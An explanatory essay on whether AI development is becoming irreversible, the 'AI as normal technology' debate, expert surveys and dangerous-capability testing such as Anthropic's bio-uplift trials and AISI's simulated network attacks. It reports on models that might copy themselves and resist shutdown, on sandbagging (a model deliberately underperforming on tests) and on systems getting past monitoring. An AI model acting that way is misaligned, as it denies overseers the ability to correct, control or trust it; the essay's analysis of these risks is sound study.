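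The METR investigation published in November, after the 9% estimate, attributed most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026), an opinion column, adds that more computing power could not explain the acceleration. So 9% may already be too low, at least for Anthropic. But self-sustaining progress would keep accelerating even if the company stopped hiring and buying chips, and a faster pace alone does not show that this would happen.

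There is less evidence that AI research has advanced beyond human understanding. Axios noted in August that people still choose the research goals, check the results and run the computing infrastructure. In one Anthropic experiment that Shivam describes, Claude agents closed 97% of a performance gap on a safety research problem, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and Anthropic found that its models still had much poorer judgement in choosing goals. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that even Altman thinks the line has been crossed, since Altman had recently said that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028.

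People inside the companies have made bolder statements since the summer. *2027*, by The Random Archivist, quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", with researchers and models working together on the next models. The source is a personal blog, so this is weak evidence.

A self-sustaining acceleration could be reversible. It would need chips and electricity, and someone could cut those off if they were still able and willing to.

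### Dependence that nobody will give up

Marcus says people can still shut AI off, but that mainly greed stops them. A technology can therefore stay on for good even if people could switch it off, and a change is irreversible in practice when undoing it would require more sacrifice than anyone will accept. The test for this kind of threshold is what people would lose by giving the technology up.

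Altman wrote in 2025 that hundreds of millions of people relied on ChatGPT every day for increasingly important tasks. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, sees the same trend as a danger. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting development of the most advanced AI, and he studies how governments could lose the ability to impose a halt. He argues that as AI becomes part of the economy, the armed forces and people's private lives, the immediate drawbacks of restraint grow, and they are much easier to see than the risks of carrying on.

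So far, most businesses could probably manage without AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Marcus points to companies that cut staff because of AI and then quietly rehired people. However, executives' estimates of productivity are crude and can miss a programmer or a student who would now struggle without a chatbot.

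Investors have more at stake. ABC News observes that the stock market and the economy increasingly rely on massive spending on AI. They depend on further progress rather than on today's models, because the data centres that companies are building now will pay off only if AI keeps improving. Barnett's proposed restraint would leave existing systems running, so a hospital or a school could keep what it already used, and investors would bear most of the immediate loss. He rates dependence as difficult, but not almost impossible, to reverse.

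### Released weights and the power to restrain

A model's weights are the numbers set during training. A company that keeps them on its own servers can withdraw the model, repair it, or cut off a customer who misuses it. Publishing the weights gives up this control, because nobody can recall the copies once thousands of people have downloaded them. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training such a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but Barnett notes that a cluster of only a few can run it. Anyone with a copy can also modify it, so safeguards that the developer trained into it may not last.

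Barnett argues that the difficulty starts even before release. Ordinary training leaves many copies of a model on different chips, and a developer that deleted them all could not reliably prove it to a rival government. If the model could also run without human help, copy itself to new servers and resist attempts to shut it down, the options for stopping it would be desperate. He mentions a RAND report that explores using high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics on the ground, and warns that even this might fail because some data centres are shielded.

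He lists fifteen ways in which governments could lose the power to restrain AI, and rates four of them as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible to reverse. The last group includes the development or release of a catastrophically dangerous model. It also includes progress in algorithms, because nobody can make researchers forget a method. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 400 in five years. Inspectors can find a building with 100,000 chips much more easily than one with 400. He rates company lobbying and states' refusal to allow inspections as reversible, since a later government can change its mind.

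Barnett's ratings are his own judgements, and they assume a plan in which governments ban training above a certain amount of computing. Some of the fifteen would matter less to a government that relied on, say, making developers pay for the harm they cause. The case of released weights is stronger than the rest because it depends only on people being able to copy files.

An irreversible step is not necessarily dangerous. Developers have published the weights of many models and cannot recall them, but there is no reason to want a weak model's weights back. Barnett treats the systems that existed when he wrote as not catastrophically dangerous and would let people keep running them. Most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, and a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. So in 2026 governments can still restrain AI, although their ability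 to do so is weakening.

Even the year's most alarmed warnings mostly concern a threshold that has not yet been crossed. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that how humanity acts over the next year will matter greatly. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported this as a warning of an approaching point of no return. The Business Times reported that Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, was "very worried" that humanity might lose control of its future within three to twelve months. In July more than 1,100 researchers at the leading companies asked governments to prepare ways of slowing AI development, which would make little sense if they thought it was already too late.

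Barnett agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that nobody can point to a visible threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that no test result is a reason for sudden alarm, but Barnett concludes that governments should act early, because they may learn where the threshold was only after crossing it. Publishing a model's weights is an exception where the threshold is visible, since somebody decides to do it and it happens on a known date, though it may still be unclear then whether the model is dangerous.

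### Why irreversibility changes the decision

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out how to decide whether to take an irreversible step. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land before anyone knows how valuable it would be if preserved. Building now gives up the chance to wait, learn more and then choose. An irreversible project therefore needs a higher expected benefit than an otherwise similar reversible one to be worth doing, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks. Henry showed that people who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often.

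Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being harmful. Deploying it gains 10 if it is harmless and loses 50 if it is harmful. The developer could wait to find out which it is, but the delay would reduce the gain by 2.

| Choice | If harmless (90%) | If harmful (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, with no way back | 10 | −50 | 4 |
| Wait, learn, then decide | 8 | 0 | 7.2 |
| Deploy now, and undo it if harmful | 10 | −5 | 8.5 |

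Deploying now has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so a developer who considered only that figure would deploy. Waiting has a higher expected value, 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, because a developer who learns that the model is harmful never deploys it. But if the developer can undo the deployment at a total loss of 5, deploying now is better than waiting, with an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5, even though the model and the odds are the same.

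Publishing weights belongs in the top row. Offering the same model through a company's own servers may belong in the bottom row, but only if the company notices the harm and withdraws the model before most of the damage is done. With these numbers, deploying first is still better if the total loss from a harmful deployment is below 18.

Waiting is only worth something if the developer learns from it. If the test never raises a false alarm, it needs to catch a harmful model only a little more than a third of the time for waiting to beat an irreversible deployment. Competition is a bigger problem than an imperfect test. If a rival will publish an equally dangerous model in the meantime, the developer faces the 10% chance of losing 50 whatever it does, so waiting is worth only 2.2 and deploying now is better. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July statement, described the industry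 similarly when he wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

In 1980, David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, described a further difficulty, now known as Collingridge's dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they cannot yet foresee which changes it will need. By the time its harms are plain, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. He recommended choosing technologies in which people can correct mistakes cheaply. In the example, the loss from undoing a deployment might start at 5 and climb each year as more people build on the model. Once it passes 18, the developer would have done better to wait.

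## The case for ordinary technology, and what the two sides dispute

Collingridge's dilemma is worst when a technology spreads before anyone has learned much about it. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AGI is not a milestone, expect AI to spread slowly enough for people to learn and adjust as they go. They made their case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, and forecasters, journalists and bloggers have disputed it since.

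In "AI as Normal Technology," the claim that AI is normal technology is a description of today's AI, a prediction about how AI will develop in the foreseeable future, and a recommendation for how people should treat it. Someone can accept the description but reject the prediction.

### What "normal" means

Electricity and the internet are normal technologies in this sense, although both transformed the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent (far more capable than any human). In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title, but it would not have told readers that they were offering an alternative to that picture.

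Normal technologies can do a great deal of harm. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, notes that they have often come with financial bubbles, monopolies such as Standard Oil, lost jobs, and a dangerous early period before regulation caught up, as in American meatpacking and coal mining. Calling language models "normal" therefore doesn't mean that they are low-risk or in the same class as pocket calculators.

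Calling a technology ordinary doesn't mean it is predictable either. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published a forecast of the next five years. He later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over its own development. Narayanan and Kapoor call the 2021 forecast's technical predictions eerily accurate, but they note that its predictions about society were mostly in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo has conceded. Few people foresaw the popularity of AI companions or the delusions that some users developed with chatbots that flattered them. Many expected AI to manipulate elections, but by September 2025 this had not happened on the scale they expected.

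### Why a better model changes little at first

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new method to a changed economy into stages, and expect each to move at its own speed. Narayanan's slides, which share the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, give examples, measures and speed limits for each stage.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Benchmark tests | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
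| Innovation in products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps | A model that can do a task may not do it reliably |
| Adoption by users | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | People need time to learn, and safety matters |
| Diffusion through the economy | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

A review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, applies the stages to law. Training a new language model is invention, building a better legal research tool with it is innovation, and diffusion comes only when law firms adopt the tool en masse. A model's bar exam score measures the invention but is weak evidence about the later stages because, as Narayanan puts it, lawyers don't spend all day answering bar exam questions.

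He compares the last stage to the electrification of factories. Owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little until they redesigned the building and the work around electricity, which took decades.

The later stages can also hold back the earlier ones. To improve a self-driving car, engineers need data from real roads, but safety limits how many cars they can put there before the software is good. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this feedback loop took more than two decades, while AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, needed only hours. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* asks what would follow if AGI can't be developed in isolation from the real world.

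*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project (the group behind *AI 2027*), replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. If so, the twenty-year limit came from AI's need for far more examples than a person needs, rather than from the roads, and better AI might need fewer. This argument is good for driving but weaker for drug trials, where even a brilliant researcher has to wait for patients' results.

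Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from these stages that AI will transform the economy over decades. The economic evidence has mostly supported their view so far. Thompson observed in May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, that American growth was average and unemployment still under 5%.

### Capability, power and control

Narayanan and Kapoor think that the usual worry about superintelligence confuses intelligence with power. A chess program, for example, can beat every person alive but has no power over any of them. They argue that intelligence has no agreed definition across species and no single scale. AI's effects depend instead on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but vastly more power, because they have better tools and institutions. A more capable model adds to the power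 of whoever controls it, and it gains power of its own only if people let it act on something.

They expect people and organisations to keep that control. More and more jobs would consist of specifying what AI should do and checking that it did. They see many methods between sealing a system off completely and having a person approve every step, such as audits before deployment and monitoring during use. They also expect ordinary commercial caution to help, because a system that took commands too literally would fail at unimportant tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones.

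The AI Futures Project disputes both points. It argues that a large enough gap between AI and human intelligence would be obvious, just as people can tell that Mozart was cleverer than a tree shrew even if they can't say whether he was cleverer than Einstein. On caution, it cites a July 2025 incident in which the company behind a major website updated its AI, which then called itself "MechaHitler". The company briefly took the AI down and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

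A reader commenting on *The mistake of conflating intelligence* accepts that power depends on more than intelligence, including cooperation. But the reader argues that an AI system can copy itself and pass its memories to the copies, so a single system can already act as a group.

Distinguishing a model's capability from its power is useful because it directs attention to what the model has access to. But a more capable agent will tend to get more access. A company gives an agent access to its payment system, for example, because the agent is good at the job. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore depends on organisations withholding access that would be profitable to grant.

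### Resilience

On this view, harm comes mainly from deployment, so governments should concentrate their efforts there. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They contrast this with nonproliferation, which means preventing most people from obtaining dangerous capabilities.

Phishing, in which criminals send fake emails to steal passwords, shows the difference between restricting a model and defending against its misuse. A developer could try to make a model refuse to write such emails, but the model can't easily distinguish a fraudulent invoice reminder from a legitimate one. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

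Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about jobs but not their argument about safety. They replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, where they concede that slow diffusion gives no protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before causing harm. Safety from misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how defenders respond.

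Their evidence comes from computer security. Programs that automatically search software for flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders used the same programs, with the advantage of full access to their own systems, and software became safer. The early internet was much less secure, and for a while 15-year-olds could knock major websites offline. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk again.

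Kapoor and Narayanan consider nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, but they see no equivalent physical bottleneck for AI, and freely downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones. Barnett would point to the supply of specialised chips, which is a bottleneck for training today's leading models. Kapoor and Narayanan have the stronger argument once a model's weights are public, or once cheaper methods let others catch up.

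The case for resilience doesn't depend on the rest of the normal-technology thesis. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects the claim that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs, but accepts that the thesis's policy conclusions may be correct. If AI is not a normal technology and adversaries are getting stronger, defenders have even more reason to build resilience quickly.

### Large models as cultural technology

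Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans reached a related view from the social sciences. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), they argue that it is a mistake to debate large models as intelligent agents. They instead compare the models to writing, print, libraries and internet search, which let people use information that others have accumulated.

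They also compare the models with markets and bureaucracies. A price compresses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, and a government statistic does something similar for a whole population. Both leave out most of the detail, but people can still act on them. A language model likewise compresses a vast amount of human writing into a form that people can query. On this view, language models raise the same questions as earlier cultural technologies: who gains from the summary, whose work goes into it without payment, and what it leaves out. Rodriguez Louro's complaint that chatbots erase varieties of English is an example.

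Cultural technologies can cause harm, as can markets and bureaucracies, but they do so through how people use them rather than by pursuing goals of their own. The comparison fits a base model very well, a reward-trained model less well, and an agent that takes hundreds of steps between human decisions least well. Farrell and colleagues describe where a model's knowledge comes from, but that doesn't settle how a system that uses the knowledge will behave.

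### Fast users and slow organisations

Chatbots have spread quickly among individuals. About 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, compared with 20% for personal computers after three years. The AI Futures Project also cites surveys in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Much of this use bypassed the institutions that Narayanan and Kapoor count on to slow adoption. For example, a hospital may take years to approve a prediction tool, but its doctors can use a chatbot on their phones without waiting for approval.

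Narayanan replies that the 40% who used generative AI used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. The same study put the gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both figures are a quarter of the corresponding share of hours, so the calculation amounts to assuming that an hour with AI produces about 25% more.

Those figures are old, and people certainly use AI more now. But in the 2026 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten executives had seen no effect on their firms, which still fits a picture of slow change. Surveys of users and surveys of executives measure different stages, so both can be right. A lawyer who asks a chatbot one question a month counts as an adopter even though the firm's work hasn't changed.

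The two sides disagree about whose adoption of AI matters. The AI Futures Project thinks the boldest organisations will set the pace, and its scenario requires adoption only by AI companies, governments and armed forces. Average figures for all firms are a poor guide to these organisations. AI companies have few regulators to satisfy and plenty of skilled users, and AI has already sped up research at Anthropic. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis.

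They respond to the point about AI companies by arguing that the limits that matter lie outside the AI system, in laws, customers, experiments and organisations, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. The AI Futures Project replies that a superintelligent system could help its owners get round many of these limits, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. Slow diffusion is thus a strong argument about jobs and growth, but a much weaker one about what happens inside a few companies and ministries.

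### Replacing human work in general

Past machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* argues that this can't go on indefinitely. When engines replaced muscle, people worked with their brains instead. If machines also replace brains, it is unclear what work would be left for people, and even the Industrial Revolution is no precedent. Thompson makes a similar point about self-improvement, noting that cars changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets.

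Radiology is the best-known reason for doubt. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years. Ten years later, Thompson reports that radiologists' employment and wages are still rising. Narayanan suspects that jobs are more than bundles of tasks that machines can take over one by one, which is how one common model treats them. He doesn't think the rise is due to any identified skill at which radiologists beat AI.

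He also argues that people have redefined work almost completely before. A medieval farmer would have recognized few of today's jobs as work, so a future in which most people specify tasks and supervise AI would be strange but not unprecedented.

This reply holds only while people are useful supervisors. Radiologists kept their jobs when the competing systems did one thing, such as reading a particular kind of scan. That is little evidence about a system that could also talk to the patient, consult the surgeon and check its own work better than a colleague could. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that there are few such tasks at which AI could far outperform people. Their two testable predictions are that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures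 Project sees no reason why the limit should be exactly the level of the best humans.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't predict what comes after a world of advanced but controllable AI. They compare doing so to trying to foresee computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. This is candid, but it means their description of AI as "normal" covers only a period whose length they don't give. The AI Futures Project guesses from the comparison that they mean 50 to 100 years, and objects that people should still prepare for a crisis that only their children will face.

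### Failures that nobody can recover from

Resilience works best when a society can recover from damage and do better next time. A hospital can restore its records from backups after a cyberattack, but deaths in an engineered epidemic are permanent, and nobody would be able to learn from a failure that ended human control for good. The AI Futures Project wants to prepare for the possibility that people get only one chance to handle the biggest risk.

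Part of the reply is that resilience includes prevention. For biology, Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute recommends screening orders for synthetic genetic material and tracking access to dangerous substances. Both measures could stop an attack before anyone gets hurt, whether or not the attacker used AI. Kapoor and Narayanan add that relying on nonproliferation makes the eventual shock worse, because a single cheaper training method could cause it to fail before anyone has built other defences.

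This answers the objection for misuse by people, at least where an attack has many physical steps that someone can block, but not for a system that works against its own operators. Defence usually relies on some trustworthy tools, and defenders may have none if their AI has the same hidden faults as the attackers'. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this case as by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. How much effort to spend on it depends on how likely it is, and the two sides' estimates are very far apart.

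### What AI experts believe

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements. Their answers tended to fall into two patterns, which Field calls the "controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent" views of AI. Experts with the first view tended to think that future AI would be a tool without goals of its own, that catastrophic risks were overstated, and that people could always switch off an AI that behaved badly. Those with the second view expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and wanted researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously.

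| Statement | Agree |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AI will be a tool without its own goals or drives | 37% |
| We can always just turn AI off if it behaves badly | 35% |

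These patterns in the answers don't divide the experts into two separate camps. Since 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that people generally overstate them.

Field also found that the least worried experts knew the least about AI safety. Only 21% of all the experts surveyed knew well or fairly well what *instrumental convergence* means, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying in operation. Of the experts familiar with *scalable oversight*, methods for supervising systems more capable than people, 15% thought that people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

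The evidence for that explanation is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05). The causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried read more about safety. In a small experiment within the survey, Field gave each expert one of four short texts, chosen at random, three of which warned about the dangers of advanced technology. The texts hardly changed the experts' opinions. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but if unfamiliarity were the main cause, one might expect it to have more effect.

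The sample is also a problem. Field emailed 1,090 people and estimates that about 10% replied, and people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Every average Field reports for them is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests only seven of them rated the statements. The survey is good evidence that these beliefs tend to go together, but it doesn't reliably show how many experts hold them.

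### Where their arguments part ways

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast to find where the reasoning of AI optimists and pessimists diverges. The podcast has featured many prominent people from both groups, and the study covers nearly 500 episodes, from April 2018 to March 2026.

They used language models for most of the work. Two models separately summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, then broke the summary into conclusions and the premises behind them. A third model compared their output and made the final version. It labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement. The models also added premises that the argument needed but the guest hadn't stated.

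Koçak and colleagues then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker. The models classified 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs as real conflicts. For each pair, the models listed the incompatible premises and identified which were *roots*, meaning disagreements that would remain even if the two speakers settled all the others.

Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the dangers are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of AI is impossible, both regarded human extinction as unacceptable but disagreed on seven points. The three fundamental ones were whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether many good AI systems could contain a rogue one, and whether the historical pattern of finding countermeasures applies to a disaster that allows no second attempt.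 The other four, including whether AI is more like a jet engine or a perpetual motion machine, depended on the question about gradual progress.

| Type of claim | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Nearly all the remaining roots of disagreement are definitions. The guests cited current facts more than anything else, but they disagreed mainly about how things work and what will happen. On jobs, forecasts made up 47.8% of the roots, because the guests mostly disputed whether new work will replace the old as it did before. Values seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companions, where some guests doubted that a relationship with a machine could be real, but that part of the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically reliable.

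The broad ranking is more believable than the exact figures, which look more precise than the method allows. One host chose all the guests, and what people say in an interview may not be what convinced them. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they checked the arguments against model-written summaries and did not check how they were sorted into roots and types. The models labelled LeCun and Yampolskiy's dispute about historical countermeasures as factual, although it could equally be classed as a forecast. Values are especially hard to measure, because the models had to supply 42.5% of the value premises.

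*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), by Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues, supports this view using a completely different method. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom had outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and had them debate for months. The two groups hardly converged. The worried group ended with a median estimate of 20% for the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics with 0.12%. Koçak and colleagues interpret this disagreement, like the one in their own study, as being about causes and forecasts rather than morals.

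### What evidence should move each side

If the dispute is mostly about causes and forecasts, evidence should eventually narrow it. A new model's test scores are not the right evidence, because Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that models will stop improving. When some readers agreed with them because GPT-5 was disappointing, they warned that those readers might have misunderstood their view.

People who see language models as ordinary technology should change their minds if large organisations, not just individual employees, start handing over consequential decisions within months of a new model's release and stop checking the results. They should also change their minds if their predictions about forecasting or persuasion clearly fail. The same applies if a system gets past competent monitoring that its operators had every reason to maintain, because their argument depends on people being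 able to control these systems when they try.

The AI Futures Project predicted in 2025 that AI would enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, eventually producing models that overcome the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Its members should become less worried if AI takes over most of the research at a leading company and progress then slows because of limits on experiments and chips. It should also reassure them if, after a powerful model becomes freely available, defenders repeatedly fix flaws faster than attackers exploit them. Anyone who expected mass unemployment by now already has reason to reconsider.

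In the Forecasting Research Institute's exercise, one of the most useful questions was whether an evaluator such as METR would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to close only a small part of the gap between the two sides. But evaluators can test for this ability under controlled conditions, so both sides could learn from the result before any irreversible failure.

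## Capability as a criterion

Evaluators now try to determine by experiment whether an AI system has what they call *dangerous capabilities*, such as the ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, or abilities relevant to computer attacks and biological weapons. Ordinary benchmarks measure how well a model does law or mathematics. Evaluators use dangerous-capability tests to try to find out whether a model would let someone do serious harm that they could not do without it, or could do only with much more time, money or skill.

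### From a route to harm to a test result

Testers begin by describing a route to harm: who wants to do what, what skills and money they have, and what stages they must get through. This helps them choose which stages to test. Suppose an attack has three stages, and an attacker has a 90%, a 10% and a 20% chance of getting through them. If the chances are independent, the attack succeeds 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.8% of the time. A model that makes success at the first stage certain raises this only to 2%, while one that doubles the chance at the second raises it to 3.6%. Help with a stage that rarely stops attackers therefore adds little risk, however good the model is at it.

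Testers can overlook a route to harm altogether. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the documents in which 12 AI companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. Most scored near zero for commitments to look for risks that nobody has identified yet.

Next, testers decide how much ability would matter. In April 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of the risks of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, including whether it could "significantly help" people with a basic technical education make a known chemical or biological weapon. To measure this, Anthropic had more than a dozen experts work with the model and rate its help from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). Anthropic treated a median of 2 as a meaningful signal for known weapons. For new weapons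 with effects far beyond those of COVID-19, it looked for a 4 from at least a third of the experts. The median was 2, and nobody gave a 4. Another company could reasonably have set the thresholds at 1 or 3 and drawn different conclusions from the same ratings.

Nobody can test whether a model helps people make a real biological weapon, so testers use substitute tasks. Anthropic gave biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in weapons, 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a known virus. Graders checked for 18 errors, any one of which would have ruined the procedure. People who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, and people who used Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, made 6.6. Anthropic would have considered anything under 1.8 notable, and nobody produced a protocol that would have worked.

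Anthropic points out that writing a protocol is much less than getting a result in a laboratory. The groups were also small, with 12 people using Mythos Preview and 10 using Opus 4.6. In an earlier trial under slightly different conditions, people using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than those using the newer Opus 4.6, so a difference of one error may mean very little.

Stand-in tasks also become less informative as models improve. On a set of virology questions with images, experts average 22%. Mythos Preview scored 57%, but Opus 4.6 had already scored 48%, so beating the expert average no longer distinguishes one model from the next. Anthropic conceded that Mythos Preview had reached the top of many of its most objective tests, so the company had to rely more on noisy trends and its own staff's impressions.

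Testers also have to draw out the model's best performance, because a determined attacker will keep trying. They remove the training that makes the model refuse, give it tools, and adjust their instructions when it fails. In 2024, Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic methods, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answers (Anthropic, 2026). A model may also deliberately do badly on a test, which is called *sandbagging*. So although a success proves that the ability exists, a failure may show only that the testers didn't manage to draw it out.

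### Marginal risk

A model that can recite a textbook is no help to someone who owns the textbook. What matters for a decision about releasing the model is its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to what would exist without it. For misuse, and assuming that the model doesn't tempt more people to try,

added expected harm = attempts × (success rate with the model − success rate without it) × harm per success.

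To estimate the middle term, testers compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools. The difference is the model's *uplift*. Testers often report it as a ratio, which can mislead on its own because doubling a one-in-a-million chance of success adds far less harm than doubling a one-in-ten chance.

Almost any knowledgeable model looks dangerous unless it is compared with existing tools, but the result depends on which tools count as existing. Suppose that 5% of people succeed at some harmful task with the tools of 2023, and that each new model raises the success rate by a tenth of its previous value. The first model raises it from 5% to 5.5%. A trial would need roughly 30,000 people in each group to detect that change reliably, so any trial a company could afford would show no significant uplift. After ten such models the success rate is 5% × 1.1¹⁰, or about 13%,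 even though each developer could truthfully have claimed that its model added almost nothing to the one before.

One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. Anthropic measures uplift in biology against what people could do with the tools of 2023, when AI models were much weaker. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 used the tools of 2021. With a fixed baseline, the measurements include the combined effect of many small additions.

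A fixed baseline measures how much more dangerous AI has made things since 2023, but not what would change if one company withheld one model. Withholding it may achieve very little if a rival already offers something just as capable. Both measures are useful, but a company under commercial pressure has an obvious reason to prefer the comparison with its rivals. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the whole industry.

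Someone has to judge from the test results whether a model has crossed a capability level. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had crossed its level for known weapons, but applied the corresponding safeguards anyway. It decided that the model had not crossed the level for new weapons, mainly because the model was bad at telling workable ideas from unworkable ones. Anthropic admits that both were judgement calls. The company making these calls also sells the model, which is a good reason to want outsiders to run some of the tests.

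### Mythos Preview and a simulated company network

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, can examine computer attacks more directly by having a model attack a simulated company network. In one simulation, The Last Ones, the model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from initial exploration to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to do this.

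AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73% of the time on separate expert-level exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses, which no model could do before April 2025.

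An attacker who can retry needs only one success. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, five independent attempts have an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of producing at least one. On a real network, however, the failed attempts might alert someone. AISI's simulation had no defenders, little of the protective software that companies often use, and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

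The model failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. It got stuck in the part with ordinary office computers, so the failure is almost no evidence of whether it can attack industrial equipment.

In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a version of Mythos Preview from later in its development completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, as Mythos Preview had in April.

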